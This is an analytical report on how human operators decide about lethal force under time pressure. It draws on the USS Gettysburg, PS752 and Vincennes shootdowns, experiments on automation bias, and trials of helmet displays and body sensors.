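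The correction is simple for anyone who knows the local share of hostile contacts. The classifier is 47.5 times as likely to flag a hostile contact as a harmless one (95% divided by 2%). Before the alarm, the odds that a contact is hostile are 20 to 980. Multiplying those odds by 47.5 gives about 0.97 to 1, or a 49% chance that the flagged contact is hostile. In war the share of hostile contacts is a guess, and decoys can raise the 2% false-alarm rate, so even a corrected percentage may be less accurate than it looks.

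Operators naturally want to check an alarm with a second tool. If that tool has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 18 of the 19 true alarms and fewer than one of the false ones. An alarm from both tools is then right about 98% of the time. But if both tools use the same camera, glare or a decoy that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the other. In the worst case, the second tool repeats every mistake, and the chance that a shared alarm is right stays at 49%. If it repeats half of the false alarms, the chance rises only to about 65%. An operator needs to know whether two tools share a sensor, a clock, a map or a compass before counting their agreement as two pieces of evidence.

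### Civilian harm and the weapon's own state

An estimate of civilian harm combines how far a weapon's blast and fragments reach, how accurately it lands, and how many people are likely to be nearby. Staff can work out the reach and accuracy long before an attack, but the number of people changes by the minute. For example, a hypothetical warhead that is dangerous within 30 metres endangers a circle of about 2,800 square metres, which holds about 14 people at a density of 5,000 per square kilometre. If a market has opened there since the last survey, the circle may hold 200 people, but an estimate based on the survey will still be 14.

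Very different risks can also produce the same number. "One expected civilian death" may mean that one person will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people on a bus. An operator deciding in seconds needs to know which it is, and how recently the people were counted.

Status displays show information such as the weapon's mode, position, heading, ammunition and radio link, which usually comes from the weapon itself. If the link freezes, the last healthy report may stay on the screen. A weapon with a faulty compass can report its heading to a tenth of a degree and be wrong by 90 degrees.

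### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking with missiles and drones. The Gettysburg's captain approved the shots, so a human was in the loop. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at around 17:00 on 21 December. Link 16 failed from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, according to Air Force Times. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched strike jets to defence. The switch surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors. His ship had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding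 that his watch team did not understand how or when the aircraft would return.

Fabey notes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group had by then spent several hours fighting off real cruise missiles and drones. As the jets flew back, a new team took over in the combat information center, where the crew follows the battle. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a fault.

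TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF faults that crew members had seen. Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system failed to match replies to the shared tracks. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so two returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

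At 23:25 UTC (22 December local time in the Red Sea), Gettysburg fired at a jet that was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's crew thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The strike group's military lawyer also noticed at 23:25 that what the group had identified as a cruise missile had "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, and someone said on the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

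By 23:26 Gettysburg had fired at a second jet. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet after its motor burned out. The ship also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. Word of possible friendly fire was spreading, yet the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The group staff reacted to the blue tracks too late to save the first jet. Perhaps a minute remained to save the second, but the person who had seen the tracks had no authority over the ship's weapons. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

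Ten months before the report came out, Eyer gave a more detailed account, which the published findings do not confirm. In his version, the crew correctly identified the jet twice but lost the identification both times. He says an operator on Gettysburg received a correct IFF answer from the jet before the helicopter landing, but when the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.

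The Navy mainly blamed human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake insistently enough. That summary doesn't mention the equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in the combat system.

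The full investigation covered the faulty equipment and still called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot. That may well be true of the group as a whole, but the information was spread over several screens and people, and the captain could act only on what reached him.

### Flight PS752, January 2020

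On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, and a few hours later its air defences were waiting for a counterstrike. A Revolutionary Guards unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The timeline below comes from the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), and its times may be off by up to three seconds.

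| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:23:48 | Civil controllers ask the military coordination centre to clear the flight, and it does |
| 02:43:56 | The air defence operator detects a target |
| 02:44:21 | He reports it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 02:44:41 | With no answer, he fires a missile |
| 02:44:59 | The missile's fuse activates near the aircraft |
| 02:45:11 | He fires a second missile |
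| 02:48:23 | The aircraft crashes |

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and missiles, according to Janes (2020). Its crew had not realigned it with north after moving it, so every direction on its screen was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit and flying northwest, but it appeared on the screen to be southwest of the unit and flying northeast, as an attack from Iraq might have appeared. The false position and course were consistent with each other because the same alignment error had shifted both.

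The operator launched 45 seconds after detection and 20 seconds after his message had failed. Under Iran's procedures, an operator who cannot reach the coordination centre must not fire. The procedures put a human in the loop and also required a superior's approval, but the launcher could evidently fire without that approval.

The coordination centre had cleared this flight 20 minutes earlier. The airliner was on a normal path and sending normal transponder signals until the missile struck. The Iranian investigators do not explain whether the operator's equipment could display those signals.

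The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts part of this account. Its team, which used public sources and classified intelligence, found the weapon's specifications consistent with a misalignment, which it put at 105 degrees, and thought the operator probably mistook the airliner for a threat. It had no information contradicting the claim that he fired without approval. According to Ukrinform's *Canada’s PS752 probe finds no evidence the aircraft's destruction was 'premeditated'*, the team also found no evidence that anyone had planned the shoot-down.

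The Canadian team rejected the idea that one operator's errors explain the deaths. The unit had been running for six hours, and nobody had corrected its alignment. Iran had put air defences on high alert beside an international airport, kept the airspace open, and sent airlines no warning. It also offered no real information about how it trained and supervised operators or how they were supposed to confirm a target. Canada was not a neutral party, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence. But anyone can see that information about training and supervision is missing from Iran's account.

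Four other airliners had left the same airport shortly before. If the unit's radar picked up any of them, it would have shown them in the wrong part of the sky too. Comparing one of their radar tracks with the airport's departures would have revealed the fault without any special equipment.

### What a display must show

An operator with seconds to read a display can take in very little, so it should show evidence against an attack first. If any source in the network labels a contact as friendly or civilian, that conflict should appear on the screen of whoever can fire and stay there until that person deals with it. The USS Gettysburg case, in which the friendly tracks were on a lawyer's screen, is good evidence of the problem but weaker evidence for this remedy. If old or stray labels set off the warning all night, crews would learn to ignore it or would hesitate over a real missile.

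A better-supported recommendation is to show whether each tool is working right beside its result. The right decision after getting no reply is different if the operator's own receiver is faulty. The Tornado's crew died in 2003 after a battery without the common codes got no reply, and in 2024 a new watch team on Gettysburg saw no reply from a system they did not know was failing. The change is easy to make and unlikely to make anyone's decision worse, though the evidence for it is two accidents rather than a controlled test.

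The display should also show where a contact first appeared, whether it is climbing or descending, and what labels it has already had. In 1988 the Vincennes crew had to work out an airliner's change in altitude by hand and got it wrong. A record of earlier labels might have saved the jet in the Red Sea, if Eyer's account is correct.

The weapon's status display should show when the weapon was last checked against a known object. That time is harder to get wrong than the message "aligned", which a misaligned weapon can also display. The shootdown of Flight PS752 is a strong argument for showing the time of the last check. The crew should make that check before the weapon goes live, since nobody will do it in the last 45 seconds.

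The operator should be able to see how much time is left and what the weapon will do if nobody responds. The Iranian operator waited 20 seconds after his message failed, and the published timeline does not show that he knew how long he could safely wait. A countdown might have encouraged him to try the radio again, but it might also have hurried him, so designers should test it on operators under pressure before relying on it.

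A classifier's score is the least important thing to show on the operator's display. In the Australian experiments, labels made little difference in simple scenes, and nobody should assume they help in hard ones. If the display includes a score, a count such as "about half of such alarms here have been right" is more useful than "98%", provided somebody keeps the count up to date.

Crews also need to know about faults that their suppliers have found. Eyer claims that the Navy delivered Gettysburg's software with known defects and did not tell the crew. Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that the Navy now sends software corrections to deployed ships. That should get such faults fixed sooner, but an update can change what a familiar symbol means, so the crew has to hear about it before the next watch begins.

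## How people decide about lethal force against the clock

People who have a minute or less to decide rarely list their options and compare them. Experienced people usually recognise the kind of situation they are in and do what normally works. The psychologist Gary Klein described this in the 1980s after interviewing fire commanders. Commanders recognise the type of fire, think of the usual response and imagine carrying it out. If they foresee no problems, they act. Otherwise, they change the plan or think of another.

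*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in emergency medicine, notes that emergency staff rely on mental shortcuts because they have little time, poor information and many decisions to make. Shortcuts work well when situations repeat and people learn how their decisions turned out. A fire commander soon sees whether the fire went out, but an air defence crew may train for years without firing at a real missile, and its drills contain far more attacks than an ordinary day does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had practised for missiles much more than for false alarms, so they were readiest to see a missile.

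### What speed costs

Suppose that each glance at an unclear reading is right 70% of the time. A crew member who goes with the majority would be right 78% of the time after three glances and 90% after nine, so the first few seconds of extra looking help more than later ones. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they would not be if the radar were misaligned, because the same fault would affect every glance.

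When time is short, people's prior expectations also count for more. In an invented example, two crews are looking at an airliner. One crew started out thinking an attack was as likely as not, while the other, after a warning from headquarters, started out 80% sure of one. Each look suggests that the airliner is harmless and is 70% reliable.

| Looks so far, all suggesting "harmless" (invented) | Crew that began at 50% | Crew that began at 80% |
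|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 7% | 24% |

If both crews fire whenever they think an attack is more likely than not, the crew that began at 50% holds fire after one look. The warned crew needs two looks to reach the same decision, and if it has time for only one, it shoots down the airliner. It makes this mistake because of the warning, even though it weighs the evidence correctly, so the briefing before a watch can influence the decision as much as anything on the screen.

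### The Vincennes decision

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for a fighter. The crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats and had about four minutes to identify the plane, which had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

According to the US Navy's inquiry into the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes recorded the airliner climbing steadily in its assigned air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew reported a military code that they linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and as the aircraft came closer, they called out that it was descending towards the ship. It did not answer their radio warnings. The captain fired two missiles, and Iran later sued the United States.

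The crew's reports all fitted the idea that a fighter was joining an attack already under way. The inquiry thought that stress and a fixed idea of what was happening might have led people to distort the data without realising it. The Vincennes crew resembled the warned crew in the table, except that they also misread the evidence that should have changed their minds.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, treat the case as one of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They say that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. On altitude, this fits poorly with Ding's account, in which the display did not plainly show a climb, so the crew had no clear reading to reject.

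Four minutes was enough time to check whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An airliner climbing at, say, 1,500 feet a minute gains 500 feet in 20 seconds, so two altitude readings written down 20 seconds apart would have shown that it was climbing. But somebody had to think of checking during a gun battle, after colleagues had already said that the aircraft was descending.

### How researchers measure automation bias

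The Vincennes crew made their mistake even though the machine's data were right. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask a person to judge a case alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them change their answer. They count it as automation bias when someone switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies across several medical fields found this in 6% to 11% of cases.

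When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice pulls people:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, if an operator first estimates 40 people in a building, the software says 60, and the operator settles on 50, they have moved 10 of the 20 towards the software's number, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its number. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved an average of about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study in which the average was about 54% for family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI.

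Tests of this kind detect when people act on bad advice, but not when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. That is a serious gap for weapons with a human on the loop, where an operator who trusts the weapon too much fails to intervene.

### Experiments with simulated strikes

Hardly anyone has studied the people who use autonomous weapons. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications and found none that directly examined how field operators decide to deploy them. Most were about governance, design or development. The evidence comes instead from students, members of the public, cadets and officers in simulations.

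*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed participants images of civilians, including children, to make them take the task seriously.

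Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When the robot disagreed with them, the students changed their identification 58% of the time and the online group 67%. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that showed its answer in a text box.

When the robot disagreed, people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy", and so to kill, than to change "enemy" to "civilian". Those who changed their answer had also been less sure of it to begin with. It makes sense for someone with a blurred memory to listen to a partner that seems competent, but these participants listened far too much. The final decision had no deadline, so the experiment shows trust under uncertainty rather than under time pressure. Holbrook and colleagues called for tests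 on people with military or police experience, and other researchers have since run several with military participants.

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a survey task that 702 members of the public had done earlier. The public group came from nine countries and matched the cadets in age and university education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice, which was right or wrong at random, from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

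In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Wrong advice can mislead only someone who was initially right, so even those figures understate how persuasive it was. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing. If both groups did as well in the real rounds and half the advice was wrong, the wrong advice misled about 10% of the cadets who were initially right and about 35% of the public who were. This rough estimate suggests that the two groups differed more than the published percentages imply.

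The comparison cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. Only about half the advice was correct, so this figure would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. It probably includes many rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

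The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* comes closest to testing how operators decide under time pressure. Military cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to bomb a position, sometimes with AI advice that was obviously wrong. With the AI, they were more likely to follow wrong and morally doubtful recommendations. Time pressure did not increase this effect or, by itself, significantly change their decisions.

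*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment. The 36 participants, from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, had 15 seconds for some decisions and 4 seconds for others. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and in 2% where it clearly was not. In hard scenarios, where an attack would endanger civilians and holding back would endanger allied troops, they attacked 60% of the time.

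Before the experiment, five expert officers reviewed the hard scenarios and chose to attack only 20% of the time, according to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*. The threefold difference may reflect experience, but the officers were choosing the material and may have had longer to think.

The participants also rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 when they decided alone and 69 when they had AI advice. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. These differences are small, and feeling slightly less responsible doesn't mean that the participants made worse decisions.

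The preprint suggests that moral decisions may withstand time pressure better than researchers had thought. That is possible, but 36 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The AI's advice appeared after participants had looked at the scenario, so if the clock started only then, four seconds may have been enough for people who had already decided. Obviously wrong advice is also the easiest kind to catch quickly.

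*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested whether familiarity makes a machine more persuasive. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then answered a written dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and none of the soldiers to saving all the soldiers and none of the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%.

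The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 who had moved, 28 moved again, and 16 ended up where they had started. So the advice had a strong but often brief effect, and the latest recommendation had an advantage. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked them again. The study describes no time limit. Some cadets who worked with the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet cadets advised by the robot moved as often as those advised by the human.

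By contrast, the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found that participants were strongly averse to an algorithm's advice, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real system for recommending targets. Explanations of the advice reduced the aversion. These findings are from the abstract, as reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

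This seems to conflict with reports that Israeli staff in Gaza approved the Lavender software's targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing an investigation by The Washington Post, think early reports of such fast decisions were probably wrong. They think the targeting reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. But the reports and the experiments can both be accurate, because a person in an experiment has no superior demanding more targets, so a sceptical answer has no consequences for them.

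### Does time pressure make people lean on machines?

In theory, time pressure should make people more likely to accept a machine's advice, because checking advice takes effort and accepting it takes hardly any. Some experiments support this. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision instead of 25.

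In other experiments, time pressure had no effect on people's reliance on AI or reduced it. In the Brussels experiment, it did not change how much people relied on wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* summarises a study in which people were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's when they had more time.

In 2022 Rieger and Manzey had people inspect X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without automated advice. Salatino and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that time pressure does harm, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case where people relied on automation less when time was short. Both descriptions can be correct, since people in a hurry may follow a machine less often and still accept many of its errors.

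Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment helps to explain why results differ. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the images in each round had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number. Overall, the AI improved their estimates and reduced the damage from time pressure.

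Unlike a numerical estimate, a decision to fire cannot shift slightly towards wrong advice. Suppose time pressure makes wrong advice persuasive enough to lower an operator's confidence that a target is civilian by 20 percentage points. An operator who was 90% sure drops to 70% and still holds fire, but one who was 60% sure drops to 40% and may attack. An experiment with obviously wrong advice mostly tests people who are 90% sure, so it might find no effect even though the advice has become more persuasive. This would reconcile the results for pathologists and drone operators, but it is a hypothesis, and testing it would require scenarios that range from easy to hard.

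The timing of the advice could also matter. When time runs short, people who have already answered may simply keep their answer, which looks like independent judgment, while people who see the advice before forming a view may adopt it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that, under time pressure, showing advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In the pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), many people said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If a deadline strengthens both habits, average reliance may not change, even though the heavy users have become more dangerous.

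Expertise explains part of the disagreement. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Even with their expertise, the cadets and officers in Brussels followed some obviously wrong advice.

The evidence on how higher stakes affect decisions is contradictory. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer and tended to defer more to wrong advice, though the difference in deference was not statistically significant. The Israeli personnel, by contrast, became more suspicious of the algorithm when more civilians were at risk. No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a real attack, in which an operator who waits may die.

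The task therefore seems the most likely explanation, especially whether people can check the advice themselves. Holbrook's participants, who had only their memory of a picture that had vanished, gave way to the advice most of the time. The cadets in the easier rounds, who could compare the aircraft with a guide, rarely did. In the Australian experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the software's labels hardly affected people who could see a simple scene clearly. These studies differ in many other ways, but Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reach a similar view from 37 studies of AI advice in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They attribute the conflicting results largely to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

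On that reading, time pressure does the most harm when it removes the chance to check. Cutting the time available from 60 seconds to 40 may change a lot if the operator needs 50 to check with another ship, while even a cut from 15 seconds to 4 may change little if the operator has already seen the evidence.

### What helps, and by how much

When the AI was wrong, West Point cadets made errors 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, the biggest measured difference in a military task. If education caused all of that difference, it would prevent about ten errors for every hundred pieces of wrong advice. It probably caused less, because the academy selects its cadets and fewer than half of those invited answered the survey.

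Cadets also considered how well the adviser had reportedly been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the instructions described it as still under test. Members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets' attention to testing made them easier to mislead. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it makes honest labels more important.

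In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) had people judge, with advice from an AI, whether two photographs showed the same face. Showing the advice late, or only in some cases, made people rely less on wrong advice but also ignore correct advice more often. Suppose an AI is right 90 times in 100, and delaying its advice makes people ignore another tenth of it, whether right or wrong. In 100 cases, they would ignore nine more correct recommendations and one more wrong one. The delay would be worthwhile only if people would have got most of those nine cases right by themselves, or if following the wrong recommendation would have killed people.

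Making people form their own judgement before they see a machine's advice is a promising way to reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which steps that forced people to reason for themselves had this effect. An air defence operator could, for example, enter "friendly", "hostile" or "unsure" before the software's label appears. But this takes up some of the time available to decide, and a result from meal planning may not apply to missile defence. A fixed delay, such as the proposed five-second minimum, does less because an operator can spend it looking at the machine's answer.

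Explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the algorithm, which helps only when the algorithm is trustworthy. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias shows that the most effective designs get people to check the advice independently, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. If the software labels a lorry a rocket launcher, a picture of the supposed launch tubes would therefore be more useful than a paragraph about how the software works.

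Warnings take comparatively little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people who had been told an AI could make mistakes picked up less of its bias. A warning is most useful if it names the error (for example, "this software confuses pipes with launch tubes"), because the operator then knows what to look for.

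Crews should practice with a machine that sometimes fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Crews who train only with a simulator that never errs are learning to trust the machine too much. Planted errors can train operators as well as test them, especially if instructors mix in friendly aircraft and airliners and tell the crew afterwards which decisions were right. This also gives the crew the varied patterns and feedback that fire commanders get from their work. Nobody has measured how many wrongful attacks such training would prevent.

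## Helmet displays, body sensors and powered suits as decision aids

Worn aids are meant to help operators during an attack, after training has prepared them for it. A helmet display shows information in front of the operator's eyes, a body sensor estimates how strained the operator is, and a powered suit supports some of the weight the operator carries.

### Helmet displays

A helmet display can save the time an operator spends looking away. Suppose an operator has 24 seconds to call off a drone and looks down three times at a tablet strapped to their chest. If each look takes 2 seconds, a display in front of the eyes saves 6 seconds, a quarter of the time available. The display can also mark friendly troops in the operator's view of the scene.

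A helmet display can draw the markers for friendly soldiers in the wrong place, because errors build up at each step. Radios report where people are, a small computer works out where they should appear from the wearer's viewpoint, and the display draws the markers. For example, if the helmet's compass is off by 2 degrees, the marker for a friendly soldier 300 metres away appears about 10 metres to one side. If that soldier is running at 3 metres per second and the last position report is 5 seconds old, the marker may be off by another 15 metres. It could then appear over an enemy, or the wearer could mistake the unmarked friendly soldier for one.

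The best public evidence on helmet displays comes from the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), goggles that Microsoft developed for the US Army. They combined night vision, thermal imaging, a map and the picture from the soldier's rifle sight. In June 2022 an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the goggles and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges, by day and by night.

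*Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that the company did better with its usual equipment than with the goggles. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the goggles and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one symptom, such as nausea, headache or eyestrain. Soldiers also complained of poor peripheral vision and being unable to tell friend from foe.

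C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's 'mixed reality' goggles left troops with headaches*, citing Bloomberg News, reports that 80% of the troops who felt discomfort from the goggles noticed it within three hours, which is much shorter than a night's watch. But Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes the testers' finding that the goggles "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements". Such displays may therefore suit a commander keeping track of a unit better than a soldier deciding whether to shoot.

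These were infantry soldiers with rifles, not operators supervising autonomous weapons, and they presumably had far more practice with their usual equipment. The published results cover hits and speed, but not how often soldiers chose the wrong target. The complaint about friend and foe is the most relevant evidence on that, but it is an opinion rather than a count of mistakes.

The Army bought almost 10,000 IVAS headsets before giving up on them. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the GAO, calls them obsolete and notes that the Army never operationally tested the second version, 1.1. The program cost nearly $2 billion, according to Military Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

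*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* (Nieberg, 2026) cites an Army spokesperson who said that the third version of the headset, 1.2, had better low-light sensors and was more reliable, but cost too much to produce in quantity. The improvements may be real, but DOT&E records that the Army cancelled the operational assessment that would have tested them in April 2025.

The Army then started again with Soldier Borne Mission Command, a programme to build displays that combine night vision, maps and links to drones. Anduril, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America have contracts to develop prototypes. Rivet has delivered its first 70, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026).

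Anduril has let Army Rangers try an early version of its helmet display, which one of the company's executives calls the wrong solution for night use. The company plans to deliver 170 redesigned prototypes, with tests starting in early 2027, and the executive said the Army could choose a product in fiscal 2028. These details come from DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), which relies mostly on the company's account. The wearer can clear everything off the display at once, which seems clearly useful. No independent test results for any of the new displays appear to be public.

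The makers' claims go well beyond this. Elbit's announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily (2026), describes soldiers who "decide in milliseconds". A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light, so the machine would have to make any decision that took only a few milliseconds. Rivet wants soldiers to direct drones by speaking to AI software through its glasses. In its chief executive's example, a soldier mentions a target behind a hill and asks a drone to circle and send back video. If the drone is armed, the software must never treat the word "target" in such a request as permission to attack.

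### Body sensors

A body sensor records a signal such as heartbeat, brain activity or eye movement. Software uses the signal to estimate how hard the wearer is working, and may then simplify the display or hand a task to a machine. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of civil drone pilots, used a workload scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more meaning overload and less than 20 meaning underload. Underload could matter as much as overload for someone watching an automatic gun through a quiet night.

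The estimate may arrive too late. One common measure is how much the gap between heartbeats varies, which the software can calculate only after recording a run of beats. If it needs 30 beats and the heart is beating 90 times a minute, that takes 20 seconds. By then, the 13-second window in the earlier missile examples would have closed, and the 64-second window would have 44 seconds left.

Electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity, which changes faster, but how accurately software interprets it depends on the test. *WAUC*, a paper describing a collection of workload recordings, cites one system that sorted workload into five levels with 76.7% accuracy across seven people. Another distinguished two levels with 95.3% accuracy, but its developers tested it on only one person.

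When overload is rare, software that detects it produces many false alarms, just as software that detects hostile contacts does when those are rare. If an operator is overloaded for 100 minutes out of 2,000, and the software correctly classifies 95% of overloaded minutes and 95% of normal ones, it flags 95 overloaded minutes and 95 normal ones, so half the flagged minutes are false alarms.

Most trials with military personnel have only tried to detect strain:

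- Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, recorded the brain activity of eight US Army aviators. They describe automation that adapts to the pilot as something such research could lead to.
- *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* followed 72 US Air Force clinicians through 26 simulated missions. Their chest straps easily distinguished work from rest, but only one heart measure tracked how demanding and rushed the clinicians felt the work was.
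- *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes recordings from five French Navy fighter pilots in a simulator. The researchers had to discard the data from two of them because of technical problems or poor signals, and matched the rest to events in the flight only afterwards.

When a sensor reading and a person's own report of strain disagree, it is not clear which to believe. In UAS Vision's *Brain & Body Measures Decode Cognitive Overload in RPAS Operators*, a US Air Force researcher says that pilots report less strain than their bodies show. But *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* notes that people, particularly highly trained pilots, can also feel more strain without a matching change in their heartbeat. This matters because the people wearing these sensors on duty would also be trained.

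A few experiments used the estimate to help people while they worked. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), people did significantly better at a simulated drone task when body signals triggered the help. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* reports that people reacted faster in a realistic air traffic control task when their brain activity could switch on automation, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Brand and Schulte's *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (2021) describes an assistant for military helicopter crews that shifts work between the crew and the automation as workload changes, which they built and put in a simulator.

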